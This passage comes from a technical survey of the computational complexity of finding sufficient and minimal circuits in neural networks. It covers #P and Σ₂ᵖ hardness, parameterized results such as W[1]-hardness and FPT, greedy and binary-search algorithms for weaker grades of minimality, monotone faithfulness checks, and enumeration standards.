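A researcher might want to know how many sufficient circuits a network has before trusting the one a program returned, since each of the others is a rival explanation.

The clique network shows why counting is hard. Its sufficient circuits within the budget correspond one-to-one with the cliques of k vertices, and the triangle with an extra edge has one of each. Counting the circuits therefore counts the cliques, which is #P-complete. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting is #P-complete locally, both for sufficient circuits within a budget and for subset-minimal ones. Hardness is clear for the subset-minimal count, but the proof of membership in #P assumes a quick way to check that a circuit contains no smaller sufficient circuit. The paper gives no method for this check, and testing the removal of one neuron at a time is not enough when the effects of several removals can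 cancel out.

The paper's text describes the global counts as #P-complete too, but its proofs and summary table establish only #P-hardness. Counting the circuits within a budget is probably not #P-complete. If that count were in #P, deciding whether it is above zero would be in NP. That decision is the bounded global sufficient circuit problem, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so NP would equal Σ₂ᵖ.

### Does the gap explain misleading circuits?

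Researchers usually test circuits locally. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they define a capability by a dataset of queries and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on those queries. Some circuits pass this test but fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues say the difference in complexity between the local and global questions "partly explains" these failures.

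The theorem shows that the local and global questions belong to different classes, unless NP = coNP. It does not establish how often circuits in trained networks pass one test and fail the other.

Such a failure can occur even when the problem is computationally easy. Consider a formula with 30 variables and the terms ¬x₁, ¬x₂, through ¬x₃₀, plus the term x₁. If a circuit drops only the last term, it fails on exactly one of about a billion inputs, the one where every variable is true. A test on a million random inputs has about one chance in a thousand of including that input, although anyone who reads the remaining terms can see the failure at once.

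Simas examined a more realistic case, a digit classifier, though it concerns inputs instead of circuits. The classifier reads 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 distinct held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to preserve all its predictions, but 15 were necessary across all 4¹⁶ combinations. Simas could establish the global result without trying all four billion combinations because the classifier has a decision-tree structure.

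Hadad and colleagues repeated the greedy search, replacing the check on sampled inputs with a verifier that covered the whole surrounding region. The new circuits all stayed within tolerance throughout the region and were only a little larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 on the handwritten-digit network and 29.6 filters instead of 28.9 on the traffic-sign network. Since an ordinary search could find robust circuits once it used a stricter check, weak tests explain the failures in these small networks better than the difficulty of the search does.

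Complexity may still explain why researchers use weak tests. The verified searches covered only nearby inputs, yet took thousands of times longer than the sampled ones. Neither explanation may apply to other failures, because a new test may also change the intervention or the faithfulness measure, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that discovered circuits depend on both.

The paper also conjectures that its other questions have a similar gap between local and global complexity. Robustness is an exception, since both versions are coNP-complete. The conjecture is more plausible for ablation, clamping and patching. Their global versions ask for one set of neurons that has the desired effect on every input, which is the typical form of a Σ₂ᵖ question. So far the proofs show only that these global versions are in Σ₂ᵖ and NP-hard.

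### The class of each question

Besides robustness, the 2025 paper left open the complexity of deciding whether a subset-minimal circuit of at most u neurons exists. This is equivalent to deciding whether any sufficient circuit of that size exists, because every sufficient circuit contains a subset-minimal one that is no larger. The global version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Later papers do not appear to have settled the remaining entries. Hadad and colleagues narrow one of them by showing that, for any faithfulness check, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of checks logarithmic in the network's size. This does not give a polynomial-time algorithm, because each global check is still a coNP question.

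In the table, "open" means that the paper gave no class, and "exact class open" means that it proved only bounds. The concept neurons in the table are those whose activation reaches a threshold on every input in one set and on no input in another.

| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit within a budget | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Subset-minimal circuit within a budget | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (left open in 2025) |
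| Subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Concept neurons | Polynomial time | Open |
| Ablation | NP-complete | In Σ₂ᵖ, NP-hard; exact class open |
| Clamping | NP-complete | In Σ₂ᵖ, NP-hard; exact class open |
| Patching | NP-complete | In Σ₂ᵖ, NP-hard; exact class open |
| Quasi-minimal patching | Polynomial time | Open |
| Necessary circuit within a budget | In Σ₂ᵖ, NP-hard; exact class open | NP-hard; exact class open |
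| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-complete (left open in 2025) |
| Number of sufficient circuits within a budget | #P-complete | #P-hard; exact class open |
| Number of subset-minimal circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard; exact class open |

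## Which small quantities make a circuit question feasible

NP-hardness describes how running time grows with the size of the whole network. A researcher who expects a circuit of ten neurons may not mind if the search is infeasible for circuits of a thousand. Parameterized complexity therefore measures running time against two numbers, the input size n and a parameter k that the researcher expects to stay small.

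### FPT, XP and W[1]

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where c is a constant and f can be any function of k. The larger class XP allows time n^f(k), which is still polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent can grow with k.

With n = 10,000 and k = 5, an algorithm that runs in 2ᵏ · n steps takes 320,000 steps, while one that runs in nᵏ steps takes 10²⁰, or about 3,200 years at a billion steps per second.

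Two graph problems show where the difference comes from. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge. To look for one with at most k vertices, an algorithm can pick any untouched edge, try adding each of its two endpoints in turn, and repeat. This works because the cover must contain at least one endpoint of every edge. Each attempt ends after at most k choices, so there are at most 2ᵏ attempts, however large the graph is. Nobody knows a similar method for finding a clique of k vertices. Trying every set of k vertices in a graph of n vertices means checking up to nᵏ sets, and the known improvements still leave k in the exponent of n.

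CLIQUE belongs to the class W[1], which also contains every FPT problem. A problem is W[1]-hard if an FPT algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1]. The higher classes W[2], W[3] and so on are probably harder still. The prefix "co" again swaps "yes" and "no", and "#" marks the counting versions.

Some problems stay hard even when the parameter is small. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colouring a graph so that neighbouring vertices differ, which is NP-hard even with only three colours.

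W[1]-hardness rules out an FPT algorithm only if FPT ≠ W[1], which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The exponential-time hypothesis implies that FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026 removed one reason for believing this assumption. FPT and W[1] may still differ, because FPT ≠ W[1] does not imply the hypothesis.

### Small circuits in large networks

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons is W[1]-hard when the parameter is u, the obvious choice. The problem remains W[1]-hard when the parameters also include the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, and its largest weight and bias.

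The proof uses the clique network again. For k = 10, that network has four layers, one input, one output, weights of 0 or 1 and no bias below −44. The circuit has 57 neurons, at most 45 of them in any layer. These figures don't depend on the size of the graph, because a larger graph only adds vertex and edge neurons to the network. An algorithm that was FPT in all these quantities together would therefore give an FPT algorithm for CLIQUE.

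A question that is hard even when all the parameters are small is also hard when only some of them are required to be small. For example, an algorithm that was fast whenever the depth was small would also be fast when the depth and all the other parameters were small. Making networks shallow is therefore not enough to make the question feasible, and neither is looking only for small circuits.

Most of the other circuit questions behave the same way. The table lists quantities that leave the question hard even when all of them are parameters at once. Except for robustness, the entries apply to both the local and global versions.

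| Question | Quantities that do not help, even together | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, circuit size | W[1]-hard |
| Number of sufficient circuits | The same | #W[1]-hard |
| Ablation | Depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, neurons removed | W[1]-hard |
| Clamping | Depth, outputs, weights, biases, neurons clamped | W[1]-hard |
| Patching | Depth, outputs, weights, biases, neurons patched | W[2]-hard |
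| Necessary circuit | Depth, inputs, outputs, weights, circuit size | W[1]-hard |
| Robustness (local) | Depth, inputs, outputs, weights, biases, neurons removed | coW[1]-hard |

Patching is one level higher because its hardness proof reduces from dominating set, which is W[2]-hard. Some quantities, such as the number of inputs for clamping, are missing from the lists because of how the particular proofs work, so their absence is not evidence that keeping them small would help.

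The local sufficient circuit question is in XP, because one can try every set of u neurons. But a network of 10,000 neurons has about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten.

### Brute force over the whole network

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit is FPT in the total number of neurons, using an algorithm that tries every subset. The problem is therefore also FPT in width and depth together, because their product bounds the number of neurons.

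These theorems are correct but nearly trivial, because when the parameter is almost the whole input, f(k) can include the entire running time of brute force. The same argument works for connections, but GPT-2 Small has 2^32,000 possible circuits, or about 10^9,633. With a computer twice as fast, brute force could handle only one more connection in the same time.

Brute force is practical for perhaps 25 or 30 components, so it could work on a coarser graph. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads are still far too many, but treating each layer's attention heads as one component and its multilayer perceptron as another gives 24 components and about 17 million circuits. Testing them all on one prompt would take about two days at a hundred runs per second. This would find an exact smallest circuit but show only which layers matter.

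### Robustness against a list of suspects

Brute force is more useful when a researcher can name a few candidate neurons in advance. In the robustness problem, only neurons from a chosen set H can fail, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that the local version is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the size of H.

Suppose H contains 15 neurons. Testing every combination of failures takes 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 runs, however large the rest of the network is. If at most three can fail at once, 575 runs are enough. Testing every combination of up to three failures among 10,000 neurons would take about 170 billion runs.

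A heuristic search can supply the list of connections to test. ACDC, for example, kept 68 connections in GPT-2 Small, and testing the loss of every set of three or fewer would take 52,462 runs. If the behaviour survived every test, that would show only that it tolerates such losses among those 68 connections, not damage elsewhere in the model.

For the global version, the proof also requires a small number of input neurons, because it tries every 0/1 assignment to them. With 15 neurons in H and 20 input neurons, that makes about 34 billion runs. The paper's text describes the global version as FPT in |H| alone, but its summary table marks this as open. The claim is false unless P = NP. For any logical formula, we can build a network that computes the formula's value in one last hidden neuron, which the output neuron copies. If H contains only that hidden neuron, removing it sets the output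 to 0, so the network is robust on every input exactly when the formula is never true. Deciding whether a formula is never true is coNP-complete, so the global version is hard even when |H| = 1.

### Trees, rule sets and ensembles

Researchers have studied the effect of parameters in much more detail for explanations based on input features. Such an explanation is usually a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the decision whatever values the other features take. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies such explanations for decision trees, sets and lists of if-then rules, and ensembles that decide by majority vote. The table gives its results for finding a smallest sufficient reason.

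| Model | What is small | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | The reason | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Ensemble of trees | The number of trees, and the leaves of the rarer class in each | FPT |
| Ensemble of trees | Only the size of each tree | coNP-hard even at a constant size |
| One rule set or list | The reason | coNP-hard even at a constant size |
| One rule set or list | Only the length of each rule | coNP-hard even at a constant length |
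| Ensemble of rule sets or lists | The number of rule sets or lists, and the rules in each | FPT |

The parameters that make the question feasible all limit the model's complexity. A small answer is again not enough, even for a single decision tree, which people usually consider easy to interpret.

Bassan and colleagues study the case where only the number of models in the ensemble is small. With k trees of m leaves each, an input ends at one leaf in every tree, so there are at most mᵏ combinations of leaves. To check a proposed sufficient reason, one can search these combinations for one that agrees with the fixed features but produces a different decision. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, while ten give 10²⁰. The check is coW[1]-complete in k, so k probably has to stay in the exponent. If m is bounded by a constant, the bound mᵏ depends only on k, and the check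 becomes FPT.

Ensembles of linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, are much harder. Checking a sufficient reason is already coNP-complete for an ensemble of two. The proof starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. One linear model can test whether a sum is at least the target and another whether it is at most the target, so together they test for equality. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for an ensemble of five is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

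This matters for neural networks because each neuron also computes a weighted sum. But subset sum is hard only when the numbers are long. If the weights are small integers, one can tabulate the possible sums, and the case of two linear models becomes feasible. Circuit search stays hard even with small weights, because the clique networks use only zeros and ones.

### Tree-like networks

Many hard graph problems become easy on trees, because an algorithm can solve each branch separately and combine the results. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To calculate it, one covers the graph with overlapping groups of vertices and arranges the groups in a tree. Both ends of every edge must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any one vertex must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that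 makes this size as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1. Rank-width is a related measure that is small whenever treewidth is small, and also in some dense graphs.

Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding a smallest explanation for a Boolean circuit is FPT in the circuit's rank-width. The circuit can contain AND, OR and NOT gates, plus a constant number of majority gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. They express "these features form an explanation" as a formula of fixed length that can refer to sets of gates. The algorithm then follows from a general theorem about such formulas.

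Their result for tree ensembles follows from this. One can rewrite a decision tree as a Boolean circuit with one AND gate for each leaf of the rarer class. Without those gates the circuit is a tree, and adding each gate back raises the treewidth by at most one, so a decision tree with five such leaves gives a circuit of treewidth at most 6.

The method can also find circuits in these Boolean networks. If we add a set of kept gates to the formula and require every other gate to output 0, the theorem yields a smallest sufficient circuit, either for a given input or for all inputs. The clique network meets the conditions because its edge neurons act as AND gates and only its output neuron needs to count. Finding its smallest circuit is therefore FPT if the original graph is close to a tree.

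The theorem allows only a constant number of counting gates, but a trained network would need one for nearly every neuron, because neurons compute weighted sums. Fully connected layers have small rank-width, but that doesn't help when there are too many counting gates. Their treewidth is at least the width of the narrower layer, which can be in the thousands. Theorems that rely on general logical formulas also tend to have an f so large that nobody could run the algorithm.

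Sparse connections offer a simpler way to make the search feasible when the inputs are known. In a smallest circuit, every hidden neuron has a path to the output within the circuit, since otherwise it could be removed without changing the result. The search can therefore start at the output and work backwards, adding only neurons that feed one already chosen. If no neuron takes input from more than four hidden neurons, there are fewer than 260 million candidate circuits with up to ten hidden neurons, however large the network is. Finding the circuit is thus FPT in its size combined with the fan-in, the largest number of neurons that feed any one neuron. This is consistent with the W[1]-hardness result, because every edge neuron in the clique network feeds the output neuron.

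### Checking all inputs when there are few of them

A global search also needs a fast faithfulness check, and for continuous inputs that check is a verification problem. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that verification is coNP-hard in general, even for networks with one hidden layer. The natural parameter is d, the number of inputs.

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the network is linear on any region where no neuron switches. A hidden layer of n neurons divides a d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ such regions, and each further layer can divide every region again. With h hidden layers, an algorithm can therefore list all the regions and solve a linear program in each in roughly n^(hd) time. For one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the bound is about a million regions with two inputs and 10³⁰ with ten.

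Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that there is probably no FPT algorithm, parameterized by the input dimension d, for deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. The problem is W[1]-hard in d with one hidden layer, W[2]-hard with two, and so on.

The proof starts from a version of CLIQUE in which each vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and setting an input to a vertex's number represents choosing that vertex. The numbers come from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which every pair has a different sum. (With 1, 2, 3, 4, the sum 5 could be 1 + 4 or 2 + 3.) The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of vertices, and the network can detect the pairs joined by an edge. Its largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2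 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it does not (for k = 3, 6 versus at most 5). The network has only k inputs, so an algorithm that was FPT in d would solve this version of CLIQUE in FPT time.

The hardness extends to checking whether a circuit is faithful. The problem stays W[1]-hard without biases. In a yes-or-no network without biases, a circuit with no hidden neurons always outputs 0, so it is faithful exactly when the full network's sum is never positive.

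Limiting both the depth and the number of inputs gives polynomial time, but limiting only one does not. If depth can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input.

A related question is whether a network always gives different outputs for different inputs. With one hidden layer, this can be decided in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, so the problem is FPT in d. Adding a second hidden layer makes it coW[1]-hard, so it is probably no longer FPT in d.

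Froese and colleagues also prove that listing the regions is essentially the best possible method if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis was refuted a month after they revised the paper in September 2026, so this argument no longer supports that conclusion. The W[1]-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis.

### What is small in trained networks

Circuit size has the best evidence of being small. ACDC's 68 connections are about 0.2% of those in GPT-2 Small, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, describes circuits in general as sparse subgraphs of the model. A heuristic is enough to show that a small circuit exists, because any circuit it finds that passes the faithfulness check puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. But the problem is still W[1]-hard when parameterized by circuit size alone, and trying all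 sets of 68 connections out of 32,000 is infeasible.

There is weaker evidence that the number of inputs, d, is small. An image network can have thousands of inputs even if its data lie near a low-dimensional surface, a common assumption that Froese and colleagues mention. The region-listing algorithm can use the lower dimension directly only if the surface is flat. A researcher could reduce d to 2 by restricting the analysis to a plane, such as the one through three input points, but the guarantee would then cover only that plane.

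The number of suspects in a robustness test is likewise small by choice.

Fan-in is more promising because developers can control it during training. An ordinary transformer has a high fan-in, since each attention head receives the combined output of all the earlier layers. Weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to zero, might keep it lower. But a low average fan-in is not enough, because a single neuron with thousands of inputs can make the number of candidates large again. Researchers would have to measure both the fan-in along the paths to the output and the size of the circuits.

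Adolfi and colleagues recommend that theorists study parameters suggested by experiments, and that experimenters then test whether the ones that make a circuit question feasible stay small in practice. Their paper proves results for many parameters but does not measure any of them in trained networks.

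## Weaker kinds of minimal circuit that can be found quickly

The smallest circuit is hard to find even when it is small, so researchers may have to accept a weaker kind of minimality. The algorithms for these weaker kinds use the faithfulness check as a black box, and researchers usually measure their efficiency by the number of checks they make.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of sufficient circuit, here from weakest to strongest:

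- quasi-minimal: removing one known component makes the circuit fail
- one-removal-minimal: removing any single component makes it fail
- subset-minimal: no proper part of it is sufficient
- smallest: no sufficient circuit has fewer components

Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ ⊕ x₂
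- v₆ always outputs 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Two equal terms cancel, so the result is x₂. A circuit is sufficient here if the XOR of its components equals x₂ on all four inputs.

Of the 64 subsets, 16 are sufficient. Some contain v₁, together with both or neither of v₂ and v₃, and both or neither of v₄ and v₅. The others leave out v₁ and contain exactly one component from each of these pairs. That makes eight circuits without v₆, and each is still sufficient with v₆ added.

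| Grade | Number of circuits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | {v₁, v₆} |
| One-removal-minimal | 8 | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | {v₁}, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄}, {v₃, v₅} |
| Smallest | 1 | {v₁} |

Every sufficient circuit in this network is quasi-minimal, including the whole network, because removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output. The paper gives {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but under the paper's definitions it is also one-removal-minimal. A better example is {v₁, v₆}, because v₆ can be removed.

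### Finding a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search

Suppose we delete the network's components one at a time, in some order. The whole network passes the check and the empty circuit fails it, so some deletion must turn a passing circuit into a failing one. The circuit just before that deletion is quasi-minimal, and the deleted component is its known breaking point.

Adolfi and colleagues find such a point by binary search. The search tracks one position that passes and a later one that fails, tests the circuit halfway between them, and moves one of them to the middle. It stops when the two positions are adjacent, after about log₂ n checks. The table shows the sequence for the XOR network when v₆ goes first and v₁ last.

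| Components deleted | Circuit | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v₁ to v₆ | x₂ | passes |
| 1 | v₁ to v₅ | x₂ | passes |
| 2 | v₁ to v₄ | x₁ | fails |
| 3 | v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ | passes |
| 4 | v₁, v₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | fails |
| 5 | v₁ | x₂ | passes |
| 6 | none | 0 | fails |

The search first tests the circuit with three deletions, which passes, and then the one with four, which fails. After these two checks, it returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} with v₃ as the breaking point, without ever testing {v₁}. The search still works even though the results switch back and forth along the sequence, because it needs only one place where a pass turns into a fail.

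In the opposite order, the search tests {v₄, v₅, v₆} and then the network without v₁. Both fail, so it returns the whole network with v₁ as the breaking point. The order can therefore greatly affect which circuit the search finds. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing it with a heuristic, such as one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each component. Removing the least important components first is likely to give a smaller circuit.

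The method assumes that the empty circuit fails. Adolfi and colleagues treat this as guaranteed, but under zero-ablation a network that outputs 0 may match its own empty circuit. Hadad and colleagues state it as an assumption. (If the empty circuit passes, it is the smallest circuit and there is nothing to search for.)

The search takes at most 15 checks for the 32,000 connections of GPT-2 Small. It guarantees only that one component is essential to the circuit when the circuit runs alone, so all the others could be superfluous. In an experiment by Hadad and colleagues on a handwritten-digit network, binary search finished first but returned larger circuits than a method that tests the components one by one.

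### Greedy passes

A greedy pass tries to delete each component once, which takes n checks. It reaches a quasi-minimal circuit the first time it has to keep a component, but the circuit at the end of the pass may not be quasi-minimal. The three-neuron network from the first section outputs 1 if a + b − c is at least ½, and on the input (1, 1) all three neurons equal 1. The pass first tries to delete a, but this leaves a sum of 0, so it keeps a, and it keeps b for the same reason. It then deletes c and stops at {a, b}. Either a or b could now be deleted, but the pass doesn't go back to them.

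Repeating the pass until a full round deletes nothing fixes this. In the three-neuron network, the second round deletes a and leaves {b}. The final circuit is always one-removal-minimal, because the last round tried removing each remaining component on its own and could not delete any. In the worst case, each round deletes only one component, and the total is about n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 checks. For GPT-2 Small's connections, that would be about 512 million checks.

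Even the repeated pass can return a circuit much larger than the smallest one. In the XOR network, whatever order it checks the components in, it deletes v₆ and then stops with five components, although one is enough. Binary search found a circuit of three components with fewer checks because it deleted v₄ and v₅ in the same step.

The circuit that the repeated pass finds can be larger than the smallest one by any factor. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with an input x between 0 and 1, in which one hidden neuron outputs x and two others both output ReLU(x). The network adds one copy of ReLU(x) to x and subtracts the other, so the copies cancel and the output is x. The network can have any number of these cancelling pairs. With 1,000 pairs, deleting any single neuron changes the output, so the repeated pass keeps all 2,001 hidden neurons, although the one that outputs x is enough on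 its own.

Deleting any one component from a one-removal-minimal circuit breaks it, but this is weak evidence that every component belongs in an explanation. For example, the network's output doesn't depend on x₁, yet two of the three components in {v₁, v₂, v₃} read x₁, which might suggest that the network uses it to produce this behaviour.

### Monotone checks

These problems arise because adding a component can break a working circuit. A faithfulness check is monotone if, whenever a circuit C passes, every larger circuit that contains C also passes.

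If the check is monotone, a single greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose it returns C, and some proper part C′ of C also passes the check. Pick a component c that is in C but not in C′. When the greedy pass reached c, the current circuit D contained all of C, and c was kept because D without c failed the check. But D without c contains C′, which passes, so by monotonicity D without c must pass too, which is a contradiction.

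The argument needs monotonicity to infer that a circuit is sufficient because it contains a sufficient circuit, and this inference fails in the XOR network. Suppose the pass considers v₂ first, so that D is the whole network, and let C′ be {v₁}. D without v₂ contains {v₁}, which is sufficient, but D without v₂ outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂ and is not sufficient. The pass therefore keeps v₂, and the final circuit contains a smaller sufficient one.

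A monotone check also makes binary search more useful, because the result changes from pass to fail only once as components are removed in order. The search can permanently keep the component where the change occurs, discard everything before it, and repeat on the components after it. If k components remain at the end, this takes roughly k log₂ n checks and returns the same circuit as a greedy pass in that order. Finding a circuit of 68 connections in GPT-2 Small would take about 1,000 checks instead of 32,000.

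Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, apply a similar idea to computer simulations of fly nervous systems. Their method tries to remove a whole group of neurons at once, and splits the group into parts if the simulation then fails. They note that the k log n estimate would require a monotone check, and that theirs isn't monotone. The method still worked fairly well on a simulation of walking, where five of seven runs reached the size of a published 148-neuron circuit, using between 66 and 97 evaluations. Without monotonicity, a failed deletion doesn't rule out larger ones, so they claim only that the circuit is minimal among the deletions they tested.

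A subset-minimal circuit contains no cancelling pairs or other unnecessary parts, but it may still be much larger than the smallest circuit. In the clique networks, where all connections have positive weights, the check is monotone, but a greedy pass could still end with 137 neurons when 57 were enough. A user who wants the smallest circuit needs a different method, such as the hitting-set search that Hadad and colleagues use.

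### When a check is monotone

Ordinary checks, which replace each missing component with a fixed value, are not monotone in general. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found related problems in the criteria used for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. Under those criteria, removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one, and a circuit that counts as minimal can contain a smaller one that also meets all the criteria.

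Hadad and colleagues give a condition that guarantees monotonicity. Their check covers every input in one region, and the removed components may take any activations that they would jointly have on some input in a second region, the patching region. The check is monotone if

- the patching region contains the input region, and
- the activations are closed under concatenation, meaning that if some components can take certain values on one input in the patching region, and other components can take certain values on another, then a single input in that region produces all those values together.

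When a component joins the circuit, it computes its own value instead of receiving one from the patching region. Under these two conditions, the smaller circuit already had to be robust to that value as a patch, combined with every possible patch for the remaining components, so enlarging the circuit adds no new tests.

The first condition is easy to meet because the user chooses both regions. The second almost never holds when the components lie in successive layers. Suppose one neuron outputs x, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the next outputs the ReLU of x. The first neuron can output 0.2 and the second can output 0.9, but no input produces both values at once. More generally, if all of a component's inputs come from other components, their values determine its value, so the second condition can hold only if that component is constant over the patching region.

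The digit network in the paper's minimality experiment has fully connected layers, and every neuron outside the input is a component. To meet the condition, all the neurons after the first hidden layer would have to be constant. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a greedy pass on this network returns subset-minimal circuits. The pass may still return them, because a check can be monotone without meeting the condition.

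One can make a check monotone by making it stricter. The stricter check assigns each component an interval that contains every value it could take while the components it reads vary freely within their own intervals and the input varies within its region. It then requires the circuit to stay within tolerance whatever values the removed components take in their intervals, independently of one another. Adding a component to the circuit creates no new combinations of values, because the component always computes a value inside its interval. Some verifiers already compute bounds of this kind, layer by layer. However, the intervals tend to widen with depth, and a circuit may need many more components to stay within tolerance under combinations that never occur in the real network.

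### Subset-minimal circuits without monotonicity

Adolfi and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal circuit of any size for an ordinary check. The closest published result concerns input features. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) count a set of features as sufficient if fixing them preserves the model's decision with at least a chosen probability when the other features vary at random. Fixing one more feature can lower this probability, so the check isn't monotone. They prove that finding a subset-minimal set for a neural network's decision on a given input is then NP-hard, even if the random values come from a finite dataset. Averaging the probability over all the inputs in the dataset makes the check monotone, so a greedy pass can find a subset-minimal set in polynomial time. For circuits, averaging over inputs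 doesn't always make the check monotone. In the XOR network, {v₁} agrees with the full network on all four inputs, while the larger circuit {v₁, v₂} agrees on only two.

For circuits, a reduction from the maximum cut problem shows that the answer is no, unless P = NP. That problem asks whether one can divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that at least m edges run between the groups, and it is NP-complete. For a graph with |E| edges, build a network with these hidden neurons:

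- one neuron for each vertex, which outputs 1
- two neurons for each edge between vertices u and v, which output ReLU(1 + 2u − 2v) and ReLU(1 + 2v − 2u), where u and v stand for the outputs of the two vertex neurons
- one neuron that outputs 1 if all the vertex neurons are present, and 0 otherwise

The output neuron adds up all the edge neurons, plus m times the last neuron, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 2|E| + m.

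An edge's two neurons contribute 1 + 1 = 2 if the circuit keeps both endpoints or neither, and 3 + 0 = 3 if it keeps exactly one. The whole network therefore reaches the threshold exactly, and nothing else can be removed while all the vertex neurons are kept. A circuit that drops a vertex neuron loses the m points from the last neuron, and can make up for them only if at least m edges have exactly one endpoint among the vertices it keeps. Those edges form the required cut.

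So the whole network is subset-minimal if and only if the graph has no cut of m edges. An algorithm that always returned a subset-minimal circuit would solve the maximum cut problem, because it would return the whole network exactly when no such cut exists.

For a square with corners A, B, C and D and m = 4, the network has 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 hidden neurons and a threshold of 12. Deleting any one neuron makes the network fail (without A, for instance, the total is 10), so both kinds of greedy pass keep all 13. But a circuit with only six hidden neurons also reaches 12, using the neurons for the opposite corners A and C and four edge neurons that each output 3.

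The proof concerns one known input and a yes-or-no output, the same setting as the question Adolfi and colleagues left open. The global version is also NP-hard, because the network can be one that ignores its input. It also follows that deciding whether a given circuit is subset-minimal for a known input is coNP-complete. Therefore, unless P = NP, one-removal-minimality is the strongest of the four grades that an algorithm can always reach in polynomial time for ordinary local checks.

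## Measuring running time against the length of the answer

The algorithms in the previous section each return one circuit. A researcher might instead want every subset-minimal circuit, meaning every sufficient circuit that contains no smaller sufficient circuit. A network can have exponentially many of these, so it makes sense to compare the running time with the length of the list as well as the size of the network.

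### Three standards for listing algorithms

Johnson, Yannakakis and Papadimitriou set out the standard definitions in *On Generating All Maximal Independent Sets* (1988). Let n be the size of the input and C the number of answers.

- **Output-polynomial time** (their "polynomial total time"): the algorithm prints the whole list in time polynomial in n and C.
- **Incremental polynomial time:** given the input and some of the answers, the algorithm finds another answer, or establishes that none is left, in time polynomial in their combined size.
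- **Polynomial delay:** the wait for the first answer, and the wait between each answer and the next, are polynomial in n alone.

*A Complexity Theory for Hard Enumeration Problems* (Creignou, Kröll and colleagues, 2016) also counts the time an algorithm needs to detect that the list is complete. Polynomial delay is the strictest standard, and output-polynomial time is the loosest.

A small problem from *Enumeration Complexity* (Strozecki, 2023) shows the difference. Given a few sets, the task is to list every set you can make by merging some of them. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 3, 4} give seven answers: the four sets themselves, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}.

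A simple program merges every pair of sets it has found, keeps any new result, and stops when no pair gives anything new. It runs in output-polynomial time if it prints everything at the end, and in incremental polynomial time if it prints each set as soon as it finds it. The waits between sets can still grow, because the program has to merge each new set with all the earlier ones. Given 20 different one-element sets, it finds about a million sets and examines about 550 billion pairs.

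A better program uses a method Strozecki calls flashlight search. It builds each answer by deciding, one element at a time, whether to include it. After each decision, it checks that some answer still fits by merging all the input sets that contain no excluded element and seeing whether the result has every required element. Suppose it has excluded 1 and required 4. The only input set without 1 is {2, 3}, which lacks 4, so the program abandons this branch. It never explores a branch without an answer, so its delay is polynomial. For the 20 one-element sets, it needs roughly 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 steps per answer throughout the list.

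Steady average progress does not guarantee polynomial delay. *From Amortized to Worst Case Delay in Enumeration Algorithms* (2021) describes an algorithm that always prints its first k answers within k · p(n) steps, for some polynomial p, but takes 2ⁿ steps between the last two answers. Holding answers in a queue and releasing them at regular intervals removes this long gap. The queue may grow as long as the full list of answers, although Strozecki shows that a more careful method needs only polynomial memory.

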